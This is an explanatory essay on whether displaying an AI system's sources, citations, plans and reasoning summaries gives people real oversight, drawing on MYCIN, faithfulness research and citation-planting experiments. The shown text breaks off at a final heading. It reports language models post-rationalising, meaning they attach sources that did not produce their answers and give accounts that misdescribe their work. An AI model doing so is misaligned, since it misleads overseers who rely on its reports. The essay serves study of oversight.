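# Does showing an AI system's sources and intermediate steps give people real oversight of it?

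## What is being shown, and what would count as oversight?

Products built on large language models (programs that generate text), such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly display more than a finished answer. A search assistant lists the web pages it found and puts citation markers after its sentences. An agent, a language model that can also take actions such as browsing the web or running code, displays a plan, descriptions of its steps and often screenshots of its work. Structured intermediate context is the organised material between a request and an output: retrieved passages, citations, plans, tool calls, stored memories and listed steps. The part a reviewer sees is called the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for what an agent's interface displays about its progress.

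Developers present the trace as a way for people to check the system. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its documentation page *Citations* that it provides cited passages "so you can verify answers". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) advises builders to show sources beside the answer for the same reason, and to log the whole process so that others can audit it. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may need transparency to do so effectively.

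People cannot check a step they cannot see, so it is natural to expect that showing an AI system's sources and intermediate steps will give them oversight of it. This expectation combines the questions of whether the display accurately reports what shaped the output and whether people do better when they have it. A display can succeed at one and fail at the other.

### From a question to a cited answer

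Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages from a document collection and giving them to a language model along with the question. Engineers use it because a model's parametric memory, what it knows from training, doesn't include anything after the date of the training data or material such as a company's internal files. The question "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), is enough to show how RAG works.

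Van Duijn and colleagues divide the process into seven stages. Before anyone asks a question, software indexes the documents. It converts them to clean text, cuts them into overlapping chunks of perhaps 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and stores each chunk so that a search can match either its exact words or its meaning. When a question arrives, the system turns it into one or more search queries. It may rephrase or split the question. It may also have a language model guess an answer and then search with the guess, a technique called HyDE ("hypothetical document embeddings"). The search retrieves many chunks, 200 in the book's sample code. A slower, more accurate model re-ranks them, and the software places the best eight in the prompt, along with details such as their source and date. The model then writes an answer with citations, and the system shows the sources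 to the reader and logs the queries, the documents and their versions.

The book calls the software around the model the harness. A record is anything the harness logs as it runs. If the log lists eight passages, the prompt contained those eight passages, barring a bug. An account is something the model writes about its work, such as a citation or a summary of steps. Everything a reader could see of this pipeline before the model starts to answer is a record. That includes the rewritten queries, because the log shows which searches the system ran.

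Records show what was available to the model, which may differ from what it used. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a system can retrieve irrelevant documents and still guess the right answer, or retrieve perfect evidence and fail to use it. A model hardly needs a retrieved passage, for example, to name Berlin as the capital of Germany. With HyDE, if the model first guessed "Berlin" and the system searched with that guess, the passages agree with the answer partly because the guess was used to find them. The log would contain the query, but a reader who sees only the final list of sources would mistake the agreement for independent support.

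The system now answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, with markers pointing to two passages. One passage states that Berlin is the capital, and the other praises the city's nightlife. These markers are accounts. A reader who opens both passages can see that the first citation is correct, meaning that the passage supports the statement, and that the second is not. But the reader cannot tell whether the first passage influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage also causally influenced the statement, and they note that the output looks the same either way.

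Citation markers look the same to the reader however the system produced them. Some systems write the answer without any documents and then search for support. Others write with documents available but run a separate search afterwards to find something to cite. Wallat and colleagues classify the citations from both methods as unfaithful by design, because the system adds them after the answer is written. A model can also cite as it writes, and those citations may be faithful, but nothing guarantees it.

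Some markers are part record and part account. In the method that Anthropic documents, software cuts the documents into sentences, the model outputs citations in a standard format, and software then converts each one into quoted text and a location. The quoted words are therefore a real extract, and in another version of the page Anthropic guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents". This is useful because chatbots without retrieval used to invent titles and links freely. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the quoted sentence supports the model's statement. The model makes that implied claim itself when it chooses which sentence to cite. Even teaching material can blur this distinction. Van Duijn and colleagues describe their sample code as "tracking which passages were used", but the same generation call writes both the answer and its citations.

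### What an agent adds

If someone asks an agent to buy tickets to local museums, the work takes many steps and produces a long trace. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for a web-browsing agent, displays the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. Other systems also store memories, which are notes from earlier sessions that the harness puts back into the prompt.

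| What the reader sees | Where it comes from | Record or account |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model, before it acts | Account; the actions may depart from it |
| Log of a tool call and its result | The harness | Record |
| Description of an action and the reason for it | The model | Account |
| Screenshot | The harness | Record of how the page looked at that moment |
| Summary of steps, final answer | The model | Account |
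| Displayed reasoning | The model, sometimes by way of a second model | Account |
| Stored memory | Often the model's words, which the harness stores and re-inserts | Record that the note was in the prompt; account in what the note asserts |

A good interface lets the reader check the agent's account against a record of what it did. In Magentic-UI, clicking an icon beside an action's description opens the matching screenshot, so the reader can compare a line about choosing Saturday tickets with the page where the agent chose them. The screenshot shows only what happened, and the reader still has to rely on the agent's account for why it chose Saturday.

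Displayed reasoning needs particular care because it looks like the most direct view of how a model reached its answer. Many models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For Claude, Anthropic's current documentation says that the visible text is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and that many models omit even the summary by default. An older Anthropic guide, *extended thinking*, adds that a different model from the one answering writes the summary, in which case the reader sees one model's account of another model's account of its reasoning.

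Products differ widely in how much of this they show. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, mostly from public information. Ten gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without the detailed tool calls, so their users had little to check the summaries against.

### Sounding right and being right

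Explanation research distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper's worst case is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

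Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, however carefully they read it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. When researchers ask people to rate explanations, they are measuring plausibility.

Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. The two authors imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly drove its decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlights that look sensible and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what drove the system's decisions.

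*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) seems to take the opposite view, that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible because people use explanations for different purposes. The punctuation marks can alert someone to a problem, but they would be useless, or worse, to someone who wanted to change the decision by editing the highlighted words. The paper also argues that a faithful explanation may be too technical for its readers to use.

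Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it reached that answer. This is a general reason to doubt what models write about themselves, but it doesn't show that every such account is false. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect all of them to misdescribe the model somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input than whether it is faithful at all.

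### Three tests of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it leads to less harm or less severe harm. This suggests testing whether a person who is shown the system's sources and steps can predict what it will do on new cases, notices wrong outputs, and can change the system's behaviour by acting on what the display shows.

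To intervene well, a person needs some idea of what the system will do next. Researchers call the measure of this simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the idea to Kim and colleagues in 2016 and to a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which defined it as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. The predictions must cover new cases. A user who understands that the assistant relies on an outdated policy document instead of its replacement can name other questions it will get wrong, while one who can only repeat why it gave this answer has learned nothing about the next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is and relates it closely to faithfulness.

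A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output (overreliance) or by rejecting a correct one (false rejection). Someone who rejects everything catches every error but is no help. The most demanding standard in Gaube and colleagues therefore requires people to intervene when outputs are bad and trust them when they are good, well enough that person and system together outperform either alone.

Changing the behaviour means that the person deletes a passage, edits a plan or corrects a stored memory, and the output changes as the display suggested it would. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight requires this ability. Someone who can only watch a risk unfold, or who has only "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work, is not overseeing the system.

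The tests also apply over different timescales. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. A designer who sees a tool's performance drift over many patients and retrains it is doing systemic oversight. Noticing a single wrong output matters most to the radiologist, while prediction probably matters more to the designer, who has to anticipate future cases.

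### The chain that has to hold

A display can deliver all this only if the relevant fact is in the trace, the trace accurately represents the model, and the person notices the fact, understands it and can act on it. Sterz and colleagues give a broader list of conditions for oversight in general: causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A display mainly affects the person's knowledge. It cannot give them good intentions or keep them alert through a dull job such as supervising a fleet of self-driving cars that rarely go wrong.

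All four conditions must hold at once, so moderate weaknesses in each add up. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A fluent false account may well cause two at once, by misreporting the model and by giving the reader no reason to look further.

Ordinary engineering choices can leave out the relevant fact. In the retrieval pipeline above, 192 of the 200 candidate chunks never reach the prompt. If one of them contained the passage that would have corrected the answer, a reader who sees only the other eight cannot tell, even though the harness may have logged all 200. In the museum ticket example, a summary that omits the date hides the detail the user most needs to check.

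The trace must accurately show how the model reached its answer, except when the reader is only checking a single claim. A reader who opens a cited page and finds that it contradicts the answer has caught an error, whether or not the model used that page, because the page is evidence about the world. But the page gives the reader no basis for predicting the system's next answer, or for expecting that removing the page would change this one.

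Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it, makes people less likely to notice errors. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguishes two forms: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on advice that is wrong. A trace could counter both by putting the contrary evidence in view. It could also make both worse, because a row of citations can make it look as though someone has already checked the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues worry that a convincing explanation can lead to unwarranted trust, and then to overreliance.

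The last condition depends more on the product than on the reader. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved once a task was running, so a live trace would let users watch but not intervene. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act autonomously had none documented, and on enterprise platforms the only options were sometimes to halt every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

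## What did expert systems teach about showing the reasoning?

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules its builders collected from human specialists. Stanford University researchers built one of the earliest, MYCIN, in the 1970s. It advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. MYCIN is a favourable case for testing whether showing a system's steps gives people oversight, because the steps it could show a user were the ones it had computed. If people still had trouble overseeing it, the main reason was not that the displayed steps misrepresented its reasoning.

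### A trace that is the computation

MYCIN held its medical knowledge as if-then rules. Rule 009, for example, concludes with a strength of 0.8 that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative (a result on a standard staining test). The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues define in *Methods for Generating Explanations* as how strongly one would believe the conclusion if the premise were definitely true. The scale runs from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). When two pieces of evidence support the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the combined strength is a + b(1 − a), which rises towards 1 without passing it. In one consultation, a physician entered *E. coli* as a guess at 0.3, and three rules raised it in turn to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

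The program works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it finds every rule with a conclusion about identity and tests the rule's conditions. If a condition depends on an unknown fact, finding that fact becomes a new goal with its own rules. If no rule can establish the fact, the program asks the physician. As it runs, it builds a history tree. Each node records a goal, the question asked or the rules tried, whether each rule succeeded, and why any rule failed.

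MYCIN's history tree is a better record than the retrieval log of a modern search assistant because it shows which rules MYCIN applied and the conclusion each one produced.

Users explored the tree with two commands, WHY and HOW. Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY instead of answering. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037 with this patient's details filled in. Three of the rule's conditions are already met, because the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

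Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree and shows that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. The blood culture came from a sterile source, so if the organism matches members of the category in its response to oxygen, the rule supports each of those members at 0.9.

The HOW command moves down the tree. The physician asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, and learns that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the physician asks the same about the gram stain, the program prints "You said so [question 11]."

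That last reply is useful for oversight because it leads back to the physician's own input, which could contain a typing mistake. The reply about Rule 027 is useful because it shows that the program held "facultative" at only 0.8, although the earlier display had listed it among the facts "already established". The category conclusion will therefore be weaker than the 0.8 printed in Rule 037. All of this is in the record, but a physician who stops at the first WHY will not see it.

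The tree could also show why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. When a user asks why it ruled out *Streptococcus*, the program cites Rule 033, the only rule that could have led to that conclusion, and explains that the rule failed because it requires a round organism and this one is a rod. A list of sources beneath a chatbot's answer does not show why the chatbot didn't give a different answer.

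These features grew out of debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project by its members, the earliest version just printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. Randall Davis then developed WHY and HOW as part of a companion program, TEIRESIAS. In *Explanation*, Davis (1980) ranks accuracy above every other aim, including comprehensibility. He describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and hide MYCIN's less impressive behaviour, which would have made the display useless for debugging.

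Even so, the commands did not cover the whole program. Much of the final choice of drugs, which balanced coverage against side effects and the number of drugs, ran in ordinary LISP code outside the rules. Davis calls this the most serious example of behaviour his method could not explain.

### Following the trace to a missing rule

TEIRESIAS also let a specialist use the trace to repair MYCIN. In *Knowledge Acquisition I*, Davis (1980) works through a case in which MYCIN lists *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of a bloodstream infection. The expert reviewing the case rejects *Pseudomonas* and says that a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus* are missing. He could search the trace himself with HOW, but he lets TEIRESIAS guide him.

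TEIRESIAS starts with the bacterium that MYCIN should not have included in its conclusions and displays the rule that led to it. Rule 184 gives weak support (0.3) to *Pseudomonas* when the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod of unknown category. The expert accepts the rule but says that its first condition, that the category is unknown, should have failed because MYCIN should have inferred that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.

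TEIRESIAS then lists the two rules that could have established that category and marks the condition that made each one fail. Rule 050 applies only to infections caught in hospital, but this patient caught his elsewhere. Rule 116 applies only when the gram stain is unknown, but the physician had entered it. The expert judges that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing.

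The expert types a rule in ordinary English: if the infection is a primary bacteremia and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misreads the two conditions as four, one of them about infection in hospital. Because it prints its interpretation in English, the expert sees the mistake and corrects it before the rule takes effect. The program also reports that similar rules usually include a condition about where the organism entered the body, and the expert agrees to add that it entered through the gut.

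When TEIRESIAS reruns the case, all three errors disappear. The category is now known, so Rule 184 no longer applies and *Pseudomonas* drops out. Rule 084, which needs a known category, now applies and adds the two missing bacteria.

This is about as well as correction through a trace can go. The expert used the display to find the cause, and his change had the effect the display implied. But he did not need the trace to notice the error, because he already knew the diagnosis was wrong when TEIRESIAS prompted him to judge it. The trace showed him where the error was, and he could use that only because he knew enough medicine to tell which rules were sound.

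Davis also deliberately created the error by removing one rule, so adding one rule could repair it. He says the method suits the later stages of building a system, when only a few rules are missing.

The new rule may also be narrower than the one it replaced. Davis probably removed Rule 037 from the hospital dialogue, since this patient met all of its conditions. That rule applies wherever the organism entered the body, but the new one requires entry through the gut, so a similar patient whose infection began in the urinary tract could still get the wrong diagnosis. Rerunning a single case cannot reveal this. Davis lists the effect of a new rule on the rest of the knowledge base as a major problem he had not solved.

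### What a faithful trace leaves out

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, found their limits when he tried to teach medical students with GUIDON, a tutoring program he built on MYCIN's rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), he calls it "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could do for a student.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls being puzzled for years by one of MYCIN's rules: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nothing in the program represents this. A trace of MYCIN's reasoning can therefore show accurately that the program rejected tetracycline because the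 patient is six, but not what is wrong with giving it to a six-year-old.

A physician deciding whether to override the rule needs to know what harm it is meant to prevent. If the infection might kill the child, discoloured teeth may be acceptable. Someone who has only the rule cannot weigh the two, because the rule doesn't include the harm.

Clancey found that physicians often can't explain why the rules they follow are correct. The justification stays the same from patient to patient, so neither the physician nor the program has to work through it each time. The people who wrote the program's rules were not hiding anything. An explanation also has no natural stopping point. Clancey puts three steps between the drug and the rule against prescribing it (the drug binds in growing bone, the teeth discolour, and this is an undesirable change to the body), but he could have gone on into the chemistry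 of the binding.

The order of conditions within a rule had a purpose that the trace did not show. Rule 535, which concerns bacterial meningitis, requires that the patient is over 17 and then that the patient is an alcoholic. MYCIN tests the conditions in that order, so a physician treating a small child does not have to answer whether the patient drinks. The age condition relies on the social fact that children are rarely alcoholics, but in the printed rule it looks just like the medical conditions around it. A reader could easily conclude that being over 17 is evidence for particular bacteria.

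A reader could also see a reason for the order of MYCIN's questions where there was none. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it may ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. But the people who wrote the rules arranged the conditions to narrow the diagnosis step by step, so MYCIN establishes that the patient has meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial. Both sequences appear in the trace as one question after another, so a student can't tell which one to learn from.

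Clancey sorts the missing knowledge into support, strategy and structure. His main example is Rule 543, which links steroid treatment to certain bacteria in patients with meningitis.

| What a user might ask | What the answer requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this rule true? | Support: the facts that justify the rule | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |
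| Why look into this now? | Strategy: the plan for ordering goals and hypotheses | Consider the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones |
| How does the plan lead to this rule? | Structure: the classification that connects a general plan to particular rules | The bacteria in Rule 543 are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis |

The omissions made MYCIN hard to change as well as hard to learn from. When Clancey rebuilt it as NEOMYCIN, which represents strategy and structure separately from the medical rules, he needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what their clauses were for. TEIRESIAS could help an expert add a missing rule. Changing an existing rule safely is harder, because the person must know whether a condition is medical evidence, a way to avoid a silly question, or a way to control the order of the diagnosis.

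Support also matters when a case falls outside the rules. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried in a fungus that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Someone with only a list of rules could not make sense of patients who had never left home, because that requires understanding how the disease spreads.

In 1993 Clancey still stood by the three categories, but he no longer thought of a justification as the objective reason why a rule is true. He now wanted it to record what had been wrong with the rule's previous version and why someone changed it. TEIRESIAS had already done something like this by prompting experts to type a reason for each new rule.

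Clancey also wrote that, if he were starting again, he would show students cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenge them to find new cases where it failed and explain why. This is close to testing whether people can predict how a system will behave on new cases.

### Should an explanation follow the program's own steps?

If the program's own steps leave out what people need, a builder can either add knowledge to the program or write explanations that depart from its steps. The researcher William Swartout chose to add knowledge and required explanations to be faithful to the program's reasoning. Following him, Moore and Paris (1991) hold in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. They reject text that a programmer writes in advance, because nobody can guarantee that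 it will still match the program after the program changes. Instead, they say the explanation has to come from the same knowledge that the program uses to solve the problem.

Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) met this requirement by changing how the program was made. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) describes how an automatic programmer built the expert system and recorded the designer's justification for each rule. A system built this way could hold the fact about children's teeth and derive the tetracycline rule from it, so the reason it gave would be the rule's real origin. In Wick's assessment, however, these explanations seem to best suit the engineers who build such systems.

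An explanation can be faithful and still leave things out. Moore and Paris describe a system that advises programmers on improving their LISP code. It recommends replacing one command, SETQ, with another, SETF. The system's knowledge base contains many differences between the two, but the explanation mentions only the one that bears on making the code easier to maintain, and adds a definition if the user doesn't know a term. Everything in the explanation comes from knowledge that the system uses.

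Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, instead treated explanation as a separate problem. Wick distinguished the line of reasoning, which the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, which a second process works out afterwards. The second process takes some elements of the real reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, using other information such as textbook knowledge. If the expert system's strategy is too complicated for a particular user, the second process can substitute one that is easier to understand.

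Wick argues for separating a program's explanation from its actual steps by pointing to human experts, who don't remember every step they took. When asked to explain a conclusion, they rebuild an argument from partial memories and their knowledge of the field. He suggests this freedom is one reason human explanations are good. Rebuilding an argument can also expose something the expert missed the first time, and a program that had learned rules from experience might find exceptions to them while trying to justify them. Even Davis, who insisted on accuracy, thought this separation could produce shorter and more varied explanations.

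An explanation can help people without being true. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. This remained a useful memory aid even though research had discredited it as an account of why the glucose is low.

For oversight, though, a reconstruction helps only with the case at hand. Suppose a program picks the right antibiotic by adding up many weak rules, and the reconstruction is a textbook argument for the same drug. A physician can check that argument against their own knowledge and treat this patient safely, but can't tell from it for which other patients the weak rules will add up to a different drug.

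A language model's account of its own work is closer to a reconstruction than to a MYCIN trace, and it has less to build on than Wick's explainer, which started from pieces of the real record. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no separate access to how it reached its answer. Researchers now try to establish from the outside whether a cited passage influenced an answer, the kind of connection that MYCIN logged as it ran.

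### Acceptance is not error detection

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists several reasons the builders of expert systems wanted explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Acceptance was a practical concern, because a consultation program was useless if physicians ignored it. The project's survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable system. There was also a moral argument that physicians need to understand a recommendation before they act on it, because they are responsible for what they do to patients.

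The same chapter moves quickly from understanding a recommendation to being persuaded by it, though these are different things. It predicts that people who have seen the program reason sensibly on several test cases will be more likely to trust its conclusions on new ones. That trust helps adoption, but whether it helps patients depends on how closely the new cases resemble the ones the physicians saw.

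In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested how explanations affect belief. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system could give a trace of its steps, a justification for them, or an account of its overall strategy. These correspond roughly to MYCIN's rule display, Clancey's support and Clancey's strategy, respectively. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes the most.

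The result fits what Clancey found. A professional can see what the program did from a chain of rules, but wants to know why its advice is right before accepting it. Ye and Johnson's sample was small, and they expected the result to carry over mainly to fields like auditing, where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify.

A rise in acceptance is also hardest to interpret in those fields, because measuring how far people's beliefs moved towards the system's conclusion doesn't show whether they trusted it appropriately or too much. The auditors also responded most to the kind of explanation that doesn't have to reflect the program's computation at all. A designer can attach a sound general justification to a rule, and the justification will read just as well when the program applies the rule to a case it doesn't fit.

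People who work out why something might be true tend to think it more likely, even when they have no new evidence. Psychologists call this the explanation effect. An expert system's explanation may have a similar influence by supplying the reasons ready-made. The user sees an argument for the conclusion and none against it, and could become more likely to agree without checking the conclusion any more carefully.

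Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, users accept 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 74 and 16. Acceptance has risen from 70 to 90, which would look like a success in a study of acceptance. Users also reject fewer right recommendations, 6 instead of 20, which is a benefit. But they now catch only 4 of the 20 errors, down from 10. If missing an error does much more harm than rejecting good advice, as it may in medicine, the explanations have made things worse.

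To detect this, researchers have to include advice they know is wrong and count how often people reject it, as in later experiments on automation bias.

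## Did the cited passage produce the answer?

Unlike MYCIN's history tree, a retrieval log doesn't connect a particular passage to a particular sentence of the answer. The model makes that connection itself when it writes a citation. To test whether the cited passage produced the sentence, researchers change the passages, rerun the model, and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

### What a faithful citation requires

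Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation. The system must have retrieved the cited document, the document must support the statement, and the document must have causally affected the statement. A reader can check the first condition in the retrieval log and the second in the document, but can't tell from either whether the document affected the statement.

In the Berlin example, the model may have gotten the answer from the passage on Germany's capital or from its training. In either case, it may cite that passage or the one on the city's nightlife.

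| Where "Berlin" came from | Passage the model cites | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage on the capital | The passage on the capital | Yes | Yes |
| Training | The passage on the capital | Yes | No |
| Training | The passage on nightlife | No | No |
| The passage on the capital | The passage on nightlife | No | No |

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from its training and then attaches a source that seems to fit. The nightlife passage seems to fit only because it contains the word "Berlin". They argue that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. The last row of the table shows a different mistake, in which the model takes the answer from the right source but attaches the wrong citation.

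Causal effect is also hard to define because a model can have two sufficient sources for one answer. If a model can recall from training that Berlin is Germany's capital and the cited passage also contains this fact, deleting the passage won't change the answer, yet the passage may still have contributed. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is abstract and derive two more concrete requirements from it. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach the same statement another way, perhaps from memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does. Their experiment tests the second requirement because an observer who sees only outputs can't tell when a model has switched to memory.

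### The planting test

The experiment plants words from the model's own answer in a passage that doesn't support it:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
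4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

Adding "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated paragraph doesn't make that paragraph support a claim about penguins. If the model then cites the paragraph for such a claim, it has probably matched words without checking the paragraph's content.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. Its size is 104 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When they put the phrase into a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages that the model had marked as relevant but never cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for another part of the answer. These figures cover only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, 63–70%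 of the total.

The paper's abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, which is more than the experiment shows. A planted phrase attracted a citation 57% of the time in the condition where this happened most. The share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use, without planted phrases, could be lower or higher. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so in some of these cases it may have cited both the planted passage and the right one.

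### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Changing a prompt can move a citation for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the test with a control, in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words. They measure the effect of planting as

P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

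The first term is how often the model cites the altered passage with the planted words in it, and the second is how often it cites that passage without them.

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 with about 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked for exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the planted passage had to replace the original one. The planted text was the claim's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters.

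One of Khan and Bhuyan's questions is who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model names Heath Ledger and cites an article about him, which states that he played the part. They then append "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On the second run, the model gives the same answer but cites the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger is still in the prompt.

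In the main condition, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the search returned but the model did not cite. On Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. The control rate was necessarily zero, because removing the planted words restored the original prompt exactly and the model was set to always pick its most likely next token, so it reproduced the original answer.

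The study covered three more datasets: QAMPARI and HAGRID, which also draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth, which uses web text. It also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same base model using reinforcement learning (training by reward). The table shows the percentage of claims whose citation moved.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
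| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, though only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. This isn't surprising, because training rewarded the agents for final answers that matched a reference answer (and R-Search also for steps along its search), and the reward didn't depend on which passage they cited.

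The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it could still have missed an improvement of a few points. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but the agents had learned to search over several turns and might cite differently when allowed to do so.

The rates on RAGTruth are two to five times lower than on the other datasets. Its answers are longer and come from web text, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences. Either way, a rate measured on one collection of documents shouldn't be treated as a general property of the model.

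The control matters most when the researchers plant words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cites that passage somewhere in the new answer 79–90% of the time, but this high rate reflects how the researchers picked the passage and isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. They chose it because the model had already cited it, so the control rate is 100%. After subtraction, planting appears to make citations of the passage 10 to 21 points less common. When the researchers count only citations attached to the claim that supplied the planted words, planting raises the citation rate by 11 to 20 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a dependable estimate.

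The 55% for Command R+ is from this condition. Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the same phrase, so their figure probably avoids the worst of the problem. Without a control, though, nobody can tell how much of the 55% the planting caused.

The drop from 57% to 14% on the same dataset doesn't show that models have improved, because the two studies used different models, planted different kinds of phrases and allowed different numbers of citations per sentence. They also calculated their percentages from different totals. Khan and Bhuyan's total included every claim, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer.

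A zero control also depends on removing all randomness from the model, which commercial products often don't do. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, measured the effect of this randomness on citations in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a far more capable model than Qwen2.5-7B and only recently superseded. They froze the record of its web searches and had it write the final answer again from an identical prompt. Whether it cited a given document changed in 15% of cases. A planting test on such a model would need repeated runs both with and without the planted words, because otherwise chance variation could look like an effect.

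### What a moved citation shows

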